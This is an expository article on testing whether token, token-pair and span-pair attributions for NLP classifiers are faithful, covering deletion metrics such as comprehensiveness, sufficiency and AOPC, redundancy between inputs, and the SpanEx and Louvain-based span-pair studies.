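# Testing whether explanations of interactions between tokens and spans are faithful to a language model

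## Token-level deletion tests and what they miss

Given a text, a language model outputs numbers, such as a probability for each possible label or next word. An attribution is a score for how much one part of the text contributed to one of those numbers. Researchers most often score single tokens, the words and word fragments that a model takes as input, and show the scores as highlights. In a positive film review, "superb" might score high and "the" near zero. Other methods score pairs of words or phrases, because many judgements about a text depend on how two passages relate. Both kinds of score can look sensible even when they have little to do with what affected the output.

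The usual check is ablation, which means removing part of the input, rerunning the model and comparing the two outputs. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, define the simplest attribution similarly, as the output on the full input minus the output with one part removed. The removed text can be replaced with a mask token, a padding token or nothing, and that choice can change the result.

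### Faithfulness and plausibility

Ablation is meant to test faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model's output depends on. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing the two is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend and assumes the accompanying explanation describes the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that setting.

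Jacovi and Goldberg also describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use this system make better decisions because nicer-looking highlights happen to appear with correct outputs, even though the highlights are random. Better human performance is therefore not evidence of faithfulness, and Jacovi and Goldberg would exclude human ratings and human-marked answers from faithfulness tests. A person who could judge whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

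That leaves the model's own behaviour as evidence, and deletion is the most direct way to get it.

### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the perturbation curve

The standard deletion measures come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which human annotators marked the snippets that support each label. The snippets that an explanation selects form its rationale, r. Write f(x) for the probability that the model gives its original prediction on the full input x. Then:

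comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, meaning that removing the rationale lowers the output a lot, and low sufficiency, meaning that the rationale alone mostly preserves the output. Suppose the model gives its prediction a probability of 0.90, which falls to 0.30 without the rationale and to 0.80 with only the rationale. Comprehensiveness is then 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.10. Either score is negative if removing text makes the model more confident.

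Token scores need one more step, because they rank the tokens without saying where the rationale ends. DeYoung and colleagues offer two solutions. One takes as many top-ranked tokens as human annotators marked on average in that dataset. The other averages over several cut-offs, an idea from image classification: Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, scored heatmaps by perturbing regions of a picture in order of their supposed relevance. The average is known as the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. With K cut-offs it is

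AOPC = 1/(K + 1) × the sum, for k = 0 to K, of [f(x) − f(x without the top tokens up to cut-off k)]

The benchmark deletes tokens at five cut-offs, the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent, and averages the drops in probability. The average also includes a k = 0 term, which is zero because nothing is deleted. If the probability starts at 0.90 and falls to 0.85, 0.80, 0.60, 0.45 and 0.30, the drops are 0.05, 0.10, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60. They sum to 1.50, and dividing by the six terms gives an AOPC of 0.25. The sufficiency version keeps the top tokens at each cut-off instead of deleting them.

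A score of 0.25 is hard to judge without knowing what a meaningless ranking would get, so DeYoung and colleagues also report results for random token scores. On their film-review classifier, random scores reached a comprehensiveness of 0.058. Attention weights, which set how much a model draws on each token, reached 0.129. LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input, reached 0.187. By this measure LIME was more faithful than attention, but attention was much more plausible, as measured by the area under a precision-recall curve for agreement with the human-marked snippets. Attention scored 0.417 on agreement, while LIME scored 0.280, barely above the 0.259 for random scores.

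Some of LIME's lead may be an artefact of the test. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) lists among the known criticisms of deletion metrics that they behave like attribution methods themselves, and so may favour methods that resemble them. LIME resembles the deletion test because both perturb the input.

### When two sentences interact

A ranking of single tokens makes sense as an explanation only if some parts of the input matter more than others and the parts contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the linearity assumption. They report that the literature relies on it but do not endorse it, and a counterexample needs only two sentences.

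A model must answer the question "When did the bridge open?" from a text with two relevant sentences, A and B. In one version, A reads "The bridge opened in 1932" and B repeats the date in a caption, so either sentence is enough. In another version, A reads "The bridge opened in the year the mayor took office" and B gives that year as 1932, so the answer needs both. The output counts as 1 when the model answers correctly and 0 when it does not. The table adds a third case, in which each sentence independently contributes half.

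| Case | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Drop from deleting A | Drop from deleting B | Drop from deleting both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions add | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Either suffices | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When two sentences contribute additively, the drops from deleting each one alone sum to the drop from deleting both, and token-style scores fully describe the effect. When either sentence is enough for the answer, only deleting both has an effect, so a test that removes one sentence at a time gives both a score of zero. When the answer needs both sentences, deleting either one removes the whole effect, so the single drops sum to 2, twice the joint drop of 1. The interaction contrast measures this mismatch, the sum of the single drops minus the joint drop. It is −1 when either sentence is enough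 and +1 when both are needed.

No other choice of single scores solves this problem. Edin and colleagues point out that a common requirement on attributions is impossible to meet in the either-suffices case. The two scores should sum to the effect of deleting both sentences, which is 1, but each should also equal the effect of deleting its own sentence, which is 0. In the both-needed case, each score should be 1, but the two should also sum to 1. A method can give each sentence 0.5 in all three cases, but then the scores are identical for three models that behave quite differently. Jumelet and Zuidema similarly object that single-feature scores lump interactions in with everything else, so a reader cannot tell whether a large score belongs to the feature alone or to its combination with a neighbour.

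AOPC deletes tokens cumulatively, which avoids the problem only if the ranking is already right. Edin and colleagues work through two toy models with four yes-or-no inputs. The first outputs 0.7 if x1 or x2 is present, plus 0.3 if x3 or x4 is present; the second has "and" in place of each "or". They tried every deletion order and averaged the drop in output over the four steps. The highest comprehensiveness was 0.6 for the "or" model and 0.925 for the "and" model, so even a perfect ranking scores lower when inputs duplicate each other. Reaching 0.6 for the "or" model requires deleting x1 and x2 before the other two. Single deletions give no reason to choose that order, because deleting any one input leaves the output unchanged. Breaking the tie as x1, x3, x4, x2 gives 0.325, the lowest possible score.

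The ceiling moves in trained models as well. On short Yelp reviews Edin and colleagues found an upper limit of around 0.3 for one classifier and 0.8 for another, so that the 0.25 of the earlier example would be near the best possible for the first and poor for the second. They propose rescaling each score between the lowest and highest values that the model can reach on that input. Rescaling often changed which model looked most faithfully explained, but it mostly preserved the order of attribution methods within a single model. Raw AOPC is therefore safer for comparing methods on one model than for comparing models. (Their sufficiency deletes the lowest-ranked tokens first, so its values are not comparable with the benchmark's.)

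Redundancy can also make the two basic measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, rank explanations in opposite orders. Suppose the output is 0.6 if either of two duplicate sentences is present, plus 0.4 if a third sentence is. One explanation selects the first duplicate and another selects the third sentence. Deleting the first duplicate leaves the output unchanged, while deleting the third sentence lowers it by 0.4, so the second explanation scores better on comprehensiveness. Keeping only the first duplicate gives an output of 0.6, while keeping only the third sentence gives 0.4, so the first explanation scores better on sufficiency.

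Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that such reversals are possible between comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third measure, infidelity, which compares the output changes predicted from the scores with the changes that occur. On their account, the measures test different claims rather than estimating one quantity with different errors. A highlight alone can fairly be read as "the output depends on this text" or as "this text is enough for the output", and which claim to test depends on what the explanation is for.

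### How often redundancy hides a dependence

The either-suffices case is common in real documents. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined questions about long illustrated documents, for which annotators had marked where each needed fact appeared. In 19.5% of the test questions from one benchmark, the same fact also appeared outside the marked location, often in a sentence restating a chart. In a slightly larger sample, this was true of 14 of the 26 questions about financial reports.

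They then measured how this affects a deletion test. Each input had six pages and contained at least one copy of the fact. The researchers first masked only the marked location, then every location they had found, and counted how many initially correct answers stayed correct. Across four models, 76–94% of the answers stayed correct under the first mask and 20–53% under the second. For 41–56% of the answers, the first mask left the answer correct but the second made it wrong. In all of those cases, someone using only the first mask would have concluded that the marked text was unnecessary. That conclusion is correct about the region, but it does not show that the answer was independent of the fact. Random masks of equal area changed only 3.7–10.1% of answers, so the loss of page area does not explain the result.

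The samples are small, with 25 to 32 correct answers per model. Yuan and colleagues also selected inputs that contained copies, so the percentages apply only when redundancy is present and don't measure how often deletion tests fail overall. For two of the models, too many answers also survived masking in the control questions, which were supposed to have no copies. In most of those controls, the fact was still visible somewhere. The same flaw in the main experiment would make the measured effect too small.

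Averaging over many random deletions reduces the failure but doesn't eliminate it. When Yuan and colleagues ran an attribution method of this type on the text-only model, the block holding the marked fact received about a third of the score it would get with no copy present. All the copies together received roughly the full score, so the method had split the credit among them. The marked block's average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0.

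### Tokens, token pairs and span pairs

Three datasets recur in work on interactions, and all require a model to relate separate pieces of text. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman et al., 2015) introduced SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. FEVER is a fact-checking dataset in which evidence from Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it, or is not enough to decide. HotpotQA contains questions whose answers draw on several facts, with annotations marking the sentences that supply those facts.

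For such tasks, *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of explanation. An example from *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans* (Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2023) illustrates all three. In it, the premise "Two women are running" contradicts the hypothesis "Two men are walking". A token explanation scores single words, such as "women". A token-pair explanation gives one score to two words from different sentences, such as "women" and "men". A span-pair explanation gives one score to two contiguous phrases, such as "Two women" and "Two men". Ray Choudhury and colleagues require each span to be meaningful by itself because, they argue, groups of arbitrary tokens mean little to a reader. This argument concerns how plausible an explanation is to readers and doesn't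 establish whether a model relied on the pair.

The example also contains both patterns from the table. Suppose a model outputs "contradiction" whenever there is at least one clash between the sentences. Each clash requires both of its halves, but either clash is enough for the label. Deleting "women" doesn't change the label, because "running" still clashes with "walking", and no other single-word deletion changes it either. Deleting the whole span pair "Two women" and "Two men" also leaves the label unchanged. The label changes only when both clashes are removed. Deleting "women" and "running" does this, even though the two words are in the same sentence and don't clash with each other.

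## Deleting pairs of spans that people marked as related

Ray Choudhury and colleagues extended the deletion test from single tokens to pairs of related spans. They deleted both spans and measured how much the model's output changed. They argued that in fact-checking and natural language inference, the correct label depends on how phrases in one text relate to phrases in another. Earlier methods could miss these relations because they mostly scored neighbouring tokens or sets of tokens from arbitrary positions.

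Before extracting pairs of related spans from a model, the researchers wanted to know which pairs a competent reader would give as reasons. No dataset recorded this, so they built one, SpanEx, and used it to choose which text to delete. The annotators only choose the pairs, and the effect of deleting them is measured on the model's output, so the objection that people cannot judge faithfulness doesn't apply.

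### The SpanEx annotations

SpanEx contains 7,071 instances, 3,865 from SNLI and 3,206 from FEVER. FEVER's evidence and claim correspond to SNLI's premise and hypothesis, and its labels "supports", "refutes" and "not enough info" correspond to SNLI's entailment, contradiction and neutral.

For every instance, three professional annotators linked spans in the premise to spans in the hypothesis at two levels. A high-level span is the longest meaningful phrase, short of the whole text, that relates to a phrase in the other text, and a low-level span is the shortest phrase that does. In the earlier example, "Two women" and "Two men" form a high-level pair, and "women" and "men" a low-level one. The annotators' low-level spans are mostly single words, while their high-level spans average 2.5 to 6.5 tokens, depending on the dataset and the relation.

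Each pair also has a relation. Synonyms denote the same thing ("two young children" and "two kids"), and antonyms denote opposites ("one tan girl" and "a boy"). A hypernym is the more general of two phrases. A hypernym in the hypothesis supports entailment, as when the premise mentions a "French dinner" and the hypothesis a "dinner". A hypernym in the premise supports neutral, as when the premise mentions "a couple" and the hypothesis "two married people", because the hypothesis adds something that the premise doesn't establish. Spans with no counterpart form a separate category, and an unmatched span in the hypothesis also supports neutral.

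The annotators saw the correct label and had to follow rules tied to it. A contradiction needed at least one antonym pair, and no other label could have one. For entailment, everything in the hypothesis needed a synonym or a more specific counterpart in the premise. A neutral instance needed a hypothesis span that was either unmatched or more specific than its counterpart. Instances that broke these rules went back for correction. SpanEx therefore records how readers use a fixed set of relations to justify a label they already know, which may differ from how they would reach the label unaided.

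To save effort, the annotators skipped synonym pairs with identical wording, and software added them later. At the low level in SNLI, the software added 17,872 exact matches to the 2,719 synonym pairs that people had marked.

All three annotators chose exactly the same spans for about 24% of the high-level SNLI pairs, or 65% if any overlap on both sides counts as a match. At the low level, more than half of the SNLI pairs came from only one annotator each, which Ray Choudhury and colleagues interpret as people offering complementary reasons. When all three marked the same pair, they usually gave it the same relation. Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement with a maximum of 1, was between 0.71 and 0.92.

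### The deletion test and its controls

Ray Choudhury and colleagues tested six classifiers, four built on BERT and two on RoBERTa, which are text encoders much smaller than current language models. They fine-tuned each on the two tasks and measured comprehensiveness, sufficiency and post-hoc accuracy. Post-hoc accuracy is the accuracy a model keeps when it receives only the selected spans, so higher is better.

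The usual AOPC procedure deletes text in order of importance, but SpanEx doesn't rank its pairs. The researchers therefore couldn't delete only the top few pairs, and the amount of deleted text varied widely. Deleting more text generally changes the output more, so they divided every score by the number of tokens changed.

Dividing by length makes a pair of spans look less important when it includes words that make no difference. Suppose that deleting "women" and "men" lowers the probability of contradiction by 0.6, or 0.30 per token. Deleting "Two women" and "Two men" might lower it by the same 0.6, which is only 0.15 per token, so the longer pair looks half as important. Dividing by length treats an effect as if it were spread evenly over tokens, which is close to the additive view that span pairs were supposed to improve on.

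Ray Choudhury and colleagues compared the human-marked pairs with two controls. In one, both spans are random phrases, one from each text. In the other, one span comes from the human annotations and the other is a random phrase from the other text. In both controls, the number of pairs and the lengths of the spans follow the same distributions as in the annotations. The researchers expected human-marked pairs to score much higher than both controls if a model reasons as the annotators did, but not if the pairs were unimportant to the model or one of the two texts was enough for its prediction.

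### Results by label

The SNLI results for comprehensiveness, averaged over models and annotators, are below. All values are drops in probability per deleted token.

| Label | Relation that should matter | Low-level pairs | High-level pairs | Random partner | Both random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Antonym | 0.215 | 0.088 | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Neutral | Hypernym in premise | 0.105 | 0.060 | 0.036 | 0.032 |
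| Neutral | Unmatched hypothesis span | 0.049 | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.032 |
| Entailment | Hypernym in hypothesis | 0.058 | 0.031 | 0.076 | 0.042 |
| Entailment | Synonym | 0.043 | 0.029 | 0.076 | 0.042 |

Antonym pairs clearly matter for contradiction, and hypernym pairs for neutral, but the low-level scores probably exaggerate the gap between these pairs and the controls. Ray Choudhury and colleagues list the controls only at the high level, so the comparison seems to be between single words and phrases several tokens long, and dividing by length raises the words' scores relative to the phrases'. The closer comparison for contradiction is 0.088 against 0.049, a ratio of 1.8, whereas the low-level score gives a ratio above 4.

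The exception is entailment, where an annotated span paired with a random one scored 0.076, higher than synonym or hypernym pairs at either level. High-level pairs scored worse than even two random phrases.

On FEVER, low-level pairs of the expected relation had the highest comprehensiveness for all three labels, but at the high level the random-partner control had the highest for all three. Ray Choudhury and colleagues suspect that the long FEVER spans contain too much irrelevant text. Antonym spans, for example, average 6.48 tokens at the high level and 1.42 at the low level. Span length could explain the result only if the control spans were shorter. They may have been, because antonym spans are the longest of the marked relations and the controls appear to draw their lengths from all relations together.

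Ranking the relations by each of the three measures, separately for each label, dataset and span level, gives 36 rankings. A relation that should matter for the label came first in 23 of them, elsewhere in the better half in 11, and in the worse half in 2. The two exceptions in the worse half were for comprehensiveness on high-level entailment pairs in SNLI and post-hoc accuracy on low-level contradiction pairs in FEVER.

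The 64% is well above chance. Random orderings would put a relevant relation in the best position in about 11 of the 36 rankings (31%). Chance is this high because each ranking has only four to eight entries, and two of these count as relevant for entailment and neutral.

Some of the successes also don't involve pairs. Unmatched hypothesis spans, which have no partner, ranked first for post-hoc accuracy in all four neutral rankings. The models may simply predict neutral when the remaining text doesn't connect. In SNLI, keeping only high-level unmatched spans from the premise, which should not affect the label, gave a post-hoc accuracy of 0.183 per token, compared with 0.079 for hypernym pairs, which should affect it.

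Ray Choudhury and colleagues interpret two further results as evidence that the models share human reasoning, but both could have other explanations. First, comprehensiveness was higher for pairs that more annotators had marked. Those pairs probably contain the most conspicuous words, which could affect the output individually. Second, the two BERT models that distinguish upper and lower case depended least on the expected pairs for FEVER contradictions and neutral instances, and they also did badly on the annotated instances, with F1 scores of 68.9% and 46.8% (most of the other models were above 83%). However, the annotations justify the correct label, while comprehensiveness is measured for whichever label the model predicted. A model that often predicts the wrong label could therefore score poorly on this test whatever text it relied on.

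### What the random-partner control can detect

The random-partner control comes closer than the other control to testing the pairing, because it changes only one span of the pair. Whether it does test the pairing depends on how the model uses the two spans.

Here P is the annotated premise span, H is the annotated hypothesis span, and we assume that the random text has no effect by itself. The margin over the control is the drop from deleting P and H minus the drop from deleting P and the random text. This equals the extra drop from deleting H after P. The table gives the margin and the interaction contrast (the sum of the single drops minus the joint drop) for five simple models.

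| How the model uses the spans | Drop without P | Drop without H | Drop without both | Drop without P and random text | Margin over control | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only H matters | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Contributions add | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Either suffices | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Both needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| H needs support from P | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | +1 |

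A model that ignores the premise and predicts contradiction whenever the hypothesis contains a certain word passes this test by the largest possible margin, even though it never relates the two texts. Ray Choudhury and colleagues partly guard against this by also running the control in the other direction, with the random phrase in the premise, and they report similar trends. The hypothesis-only model ties with the control in that version, so the similar trends count against that explanation. However, a model that adds up independent contributions still passes in both directions.

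Conversely, the "both needed" model combines the two spans but has a margin of zero. Deleting P already removes the whole effect, so also deleting H does no more than also deleting random text. A positive margin is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for combination. It shows that the second annotated span matters more than random text once the first is deleted.

The experiment's control seems to have been looser than this idealised version. Ray Choudhury and colleagues give one random-partner score for each label, not for each relation, so the annotated half of a control pair could apparently come from any kind of related pair. Antonym pairs might then beat the control because words like "boy" and "girl" affect a contradiction more than the spans in synonym pairs do.

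The last row of the table may explain the entailment exception. If the premise is "Two women are running outside" and the hypothesis is "People are outside", deleting "Two women" and "People" leaves "are running outside" and "are outside". The first still entails the second, because the deletion removed both a claim in the hypothesis and the words that supported it. Deleting "Two women" and "outside" instead leaves a hypothesis that mentions people and a premise that doesn't. A model that matched phrases exactly as the annotators did would therefore be hurt more by the mismatched deletion than by the matched one.

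The SNLI results fit this account. Deleting mismatched pairs had the larger effect, while keeping only matched pairs preserved the entailment prediction well, with the expected relations scoring best on both sufficiency and post-hoc accuracy at both levels. On this reading, the results look most like matching between sentences for entailment, the same label for which deleting human-marked pairs had less effect than deleting the control pairs. Alternatively, random hypothesis phrases might have larger effects on their own than the annotated ones. Deleting P and H separately would help distinguish these explanations, but the experiment deleted the annotated pairs only jointly.

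### Extracting span pairs from attention

Human annotations exist for few datasets, so Ray Choudhury and colleagues also proposed a way to obtain span pairs from the model. Testing every possible pair of spans by deletion would take far too many runs. Their method instead looks for clusters in the model's attention weights:

1. Choose one attention head in the top layer. Each layer has several heads, each with its own attention weights. One version of the method picks the head whose supposed share of the final representation contributes most to the predicted label. Another freezes the encoder, trains a new classifier on a weighted mix of these shares, and picks the head with the largest weight.
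2. Build a graph whose nodes are tokens and whose links are that head's attention weights, keeping only links between the premise and the hypothesis.
3. Divide the tokens into groups with the Louvain algorithm, a standard method for finding communities in networks.
4. Within each group, join neighbouring tokens from the same text into spans, then pair every premise span with every hypothesis span. A pair's score is the sum of the attention weights between its tokens.

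The Louvain algorithm looks for groups with more internal links than chance would produce. It starts with each token in a group of its own and moves a token i to a neighbouring group C if the move increases a quantity called modularity. The gain is

ΔQ = w(i, C)/m − [out(i) × In(C) + in(i) × Out(C)]/m²

Here w(i, C) is the total weight of the links between the token and the group, and m is the total weight in the graph. out(i) and in(i) are the total weights of the links leaving and entering the token, and Out(C) and In(C) are the same totals for the group. The subtracted part is the link weight expected if connections were random, so a token that attends heavily to everything doesn't score higher just for attending to C. The algorithm stops when no move brings a gain.

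If "Two" and "women" have strong links to "Two" and "men", the four tokens can form one group and yield the pair "Two women" and "Two men". On real SNLI instances, the method found some sensible pairs, such as "One tan girl" with "a boy" for a contradiction and "ocean waves" with "beach" for an entailment, but it also paired "feeling" with "is" and "while" with "watches".

Summing the weights favors longer spans because they contain more links. The later paper *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework* (2024) averages the scores of the token pairs instead.

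Ray Choudhury and colleagues compared the three highest-scoring pairs with the same two controls. Keeping only the extracted pairs gave much higher post-hoc accuracy than keeping control spans, and slightly better sufficiency. The controls did much better on comprehensiveness. The extracted pairs were often enough for the model to make its prediction, but deleting them often did not change it.

Redundancy explains part of this pattern, since a second clash can preserve "contradiction" after the first is deleted. But redundancy also applies to random phrases, which scored higher, so the extraction must also have chosen text whose removal had little effect, such as "while" and "watches". The top pairs can also share a span, because step 4 combines every span in a group with every span opposite, so three overlapping pairs may cover little distinct text. The random-partner control has a further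 advantage because half of its text comes from human annotators.

Sun and colleagues found the same weakness in a later comparison of explanation types. They attribute it to the extra context words in spans and possibly to the Louvain algorithm itself. Choosing a single head is another weak point, because it is justified only if each head fills its own section of the final representation, and BERT mixes the outputs of its heads before they reach the classifier. The problem remains open. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) still describes a tension in span-pair explanations between comprehensiveness and agreement with human annotations.

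### Links between evidence sentences

Every pair of spans in SpanEx connects a premise to a hypothesis, or evidence to a claim. Some FEVER claims need several pieces of evidence, which a reader must connect with each other before comparing them with the claim. Ray Choudhury and colleagues discarded the 16.8% of FEVER instances with more than one evidence sentence because these would need annotations between the evidence sentences. Their results therefore do not show whether a model combines facts from separate evidence sentences.

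The annotation rules exclude an even simpler link, between a pronoun in the evidence and the name it refers to in the page title. Each piece of FEVER evidence begins with the title of its Wikipedia page, and annotators treated the title and the text as one unit. In one example, the title names the director Sabbir Khan and the text refers to him as "he". Annotators linked the name in the claim to both the title and "he", but they could not link "he" to the title, although a reader needs that link to know who the sentence is about.

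*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) later extended the extraction method, but not the deletion test, to a claim and two evidence passages. It uses the Louvain method to extract pairs of spans between the two passages and between each passage and the claim. A language model labels the pairs as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. The fact-checking model then receives the three highest-scoring pairs and writes an explanation of its uncertainty.

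One faithfulness test inserts a random adjective or adverb into the input, measures how much the model's uncertainty changes, and checks whether the written explanation mentions the inserted word. A faithful explanation should mention the words that change the uncertainty most. For Qwen2.5-14B on one of the datasets, the correlation between the change in uncertainty and whether the explanation mentioned the word was −0.080 with ordinary prompting and 0.102 when the extracted pairs guided the explanation. This is a modest improvement in what the explanation mentions, but it doesn't establish that the pairs between passages affected the verdict. Testing that would require deleting the linked spans from each passage separately and from both together.

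## Comparing tokens, token pairs and span pairs with equal deletions

Comparing different kinds of explanation by deletion is difficult because they differ in length. The top-ranked token pair contains two tokens, but the top span pair may contain ten or more. Deleting the span pair will usually change the output more than deleting a single token or a token pair, because it removes more text. Span pairs have a similar advantage on sufficiency, where only the explanation's tokens are kept. To correct for length, Ray Choudhury and colleagues divided each score by the number of deleted tokens. Sun and colleagues instead deleted the same number of tokens for every kind of explanation.

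*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) still uses a test without this correction. It evaluates a system that flags unsafe prompts and names the spans responsible. The test deletes the first one, two, three or all of these spans, and the model's confidence in the "unsafe" label falls further each time. The paper presents this as support for faithfulness, but deleting more text would often lower confidence whichever spans the system had named.

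### Matching the number of deleted tokens

For a given input and a given k, the method of Sun and colleagues works as follows:

1. Take the k highest-scoring span pairs and collect all their tokens. A token that appears in several pairs counts once, while the same word at two places in the input counts twice.
2. Use the size of this set as the threshold.
3. Go down the ranking of single tokens until the list reaches the threshold.
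4. Go down the ranking of token pairs until the pairs contain that many distinct tokens.
5. Delete each of the three sets separately to measure comprehensiveness, and keep only each set to measure sufficiency.

Sun and colleagues call the threshold dynamic because it varies with the input and with k.

An example in Sun's thesis shows how quickly the threshold grows. The top span pairs for a FEVER claim might link "Rodney King riots" to a second occurrence of the same phrase, and "the most populous county in the USA" to "Los Angeles County". If each word is one token, the first pair contains six tokens and the second adds ten. A third pair linking "Los Angeles County" to a new two-word phrase would add only two, because the other three tokens are already in the set.

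| Span pairs (k) | New tokens | Threshold | Single tokens needed | Token pairs needed, if none overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 10 | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 18 | 18 | 9 |

When token pairs overlap, it takes more of them to delete the same number of tokens. An exact match isn't always possible, because adding a pair with two new tokens takes a list from five distinct tokens to seven.

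Matching the number of deleted tokens doesn't assume that every token contributes equally, as dividing by length does, but it still penalises spans that contain unimportant words. The earlier model outputs "contradiction" whenever "Two women are running" and "Two men are walking" clash in at least one way. Deleting the span pair "Two women" and "Two men" uses four tokens but removes only one clash, so the label stays the same. A token explanation can use four deletions to remove "women", "men", "running" and "walking", which removes both clashes and changes the label.

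Sun and colleagues replaced deleted tokens with mask tokens and recorded only whether the predicted label changed. A fall in probability from 0.95 to 0.55 therefore counts for nothing if the label stays the same, while a fall from 0.51 to 0.48 counts in full if another label overtakes it. More label changes are better for comprehensiveness, and fewer are better for sufficiency. (The paper's formula for sufficiency counts unchanged labels, but its plotted results treat lower scores as better.)

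### The twelve comparisons

The study used two models, BERT-base and BART-base, a model of similar age that has a decoder as well as an encoder. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned both on SNLI and FEVER, where they reached F1 scores of 85–89%. Three techniques supplied scores for single tokens:

- **Shapley values** measure how much the output changes when a token joins a set of other tokens, averaged over every order in which the tokens could join.
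- **Attention** uses the weight between a token and the first position in the input, taken from one head in the last layer.
- **Integrated gradients** add up the output's sensitivity to a token's embedding, the vector that represents it, along a path from a neutral starting point to its actual value.

Each technique also has a version that scores token pairs. Sun and colleagues used the Louvain method to group these pairs into span pairs and gave each span pair the average score of its token pairs. There are twelve comparisons, one for each combination of two models, two datasets and three techniques.

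The pair scores don't isolate interactions, even when they come from a method designed to find them. The pair version of Shapley values comes from Masoomi, Hill and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations of Black-Box Models based on Directional Feature Interactions*. It calculates the Shapley value of token i using only the sets that already contain token j, and then does the same for j given i. Sun and colleagues average the two results. For an input with only two tokens, this gives

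pair score = [2f(i and j) − f(i only) − f(j only)] / 4

In the three cases from the bridge example, the score is 0.5 when the answer needs both parts, 0.25 when their contributions add, and 0 when either part is enough. The corresponding interaction contrasts are +1, 0 and −1. The score rises with the contrast, but it also includes the parts' separate effects. A pair of independent tokens that contribute 0.5 each has a score of 0.25, so it outranks a pair that contributes nothing separately but 0.4 together, which has a score of 0.2.

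Ranking pairs from highest to lowest score puts redundant pairs last. Masoomi and colleagues give the example "The movie is the worst; surprisingly awful", in which "worst" and "awful" each lose their influence when the other is present, a pattern they use to identify interchangeable words. This pair would rank near the bottom, even though changing the label may require deleting both words.

### Results for comprehensiveness and sufficiency

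Single tokens were the most comprehensive explanations in 7 of the 12 comparisons, and token pairs were in the other 5. But span pairs ranked first on sufficiency in 7 comparisons, and single tokens did in 3.

Sun and colleagues compared tokens, token pairs and span pairs each with a random control of the same kind. The controls matched the average number of tokens in the top span pairs. Single tokens consistently beat their control on both measures. Span pairs always beat theirs on comprehensiveness, but token pairs mostly fell below theirs when the scores came from integrated gradients. Neither kind of pair consistently beat its control on sufficiency for FEVER, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the dataset's longer inputs.

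They attribute the weak comprehensiveness of span pairs to extra words, and the strong sufficiency to coherence, since a whole phrase gives the model more meaningful information than scattered words. But random span pairs are also whole phrases. If extracted span pairs barely beat random ones on FEVER, any advantage over single tokens there may come from keeping phrases intact rather than from choosing the right phrases.

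The way the study averages its results may also favour span pairs. The paper's equations match the number of tokens at each k, but its appendix describes adding single tokens one at a time and span pairs one pair at a time, until both reach the final threshold. In the FEVER example, the span-pair score would then average over sets of 6, 16 and 18 tokens (mean 13.3), and the single-token score over every size from 1 to 18 (mean 9.5). Larger sets tend to help on both measures, because deleting more text changes more labels and keeping more text preserves more of them. If the experiment followed the appendix, single tokens led on comprehensiveness despite their smaller sets, and part of the span pairs' lead on sufficiency could be due to their larger ones.

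### What flattening removes

A more basic objection is that the test gives the same score to any two explanations that contain the same tokens in different pairs. Before deletion, the method merges the selected pairs into a single set of tokens, which discards the pairing.

Four tokens from the running example show this. One explanation pairs the words that clash, "women" with "men" and "running" with "walking". Another pairs "women" with "walking" and "running" with "men". A third lists single tokens without pairing them. The table shows what happens to the label "contradiction" if the model predicts it only when at least one clashing pair is present.

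| Explanation, in ranked order | Delete first two tokens | Keep only first two tokens | Delete all four | Keep only all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| women–men, running–walking | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changed | Unchanged |
| women–walking, running–men | Changed | Changed | Changed | Unchanged |
| women, men, running, walking | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changed | Unchanged |

When all four tokens are selected, the three explanations get the same score. When only two are selected, the correct and swapped pairs get different scores, but only because they contain different tokens. The single-token list still gets the same score as the correct pairs, so the score does not reflect how the tokens are paired.

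Comprehensiveness also ranks the wrong pairs above the correct ones at this point, because deleting "women" and "walking" removes both clashes, but sufficiency ranks the correct pairs higher, because "women" and "men" are enough for a contradiction. Redundancy could therefore partly explain the span pairs' weak comprehensiveness and strong sufficiency, as with the pairs that Ray Choudhury and colleagues extracted.

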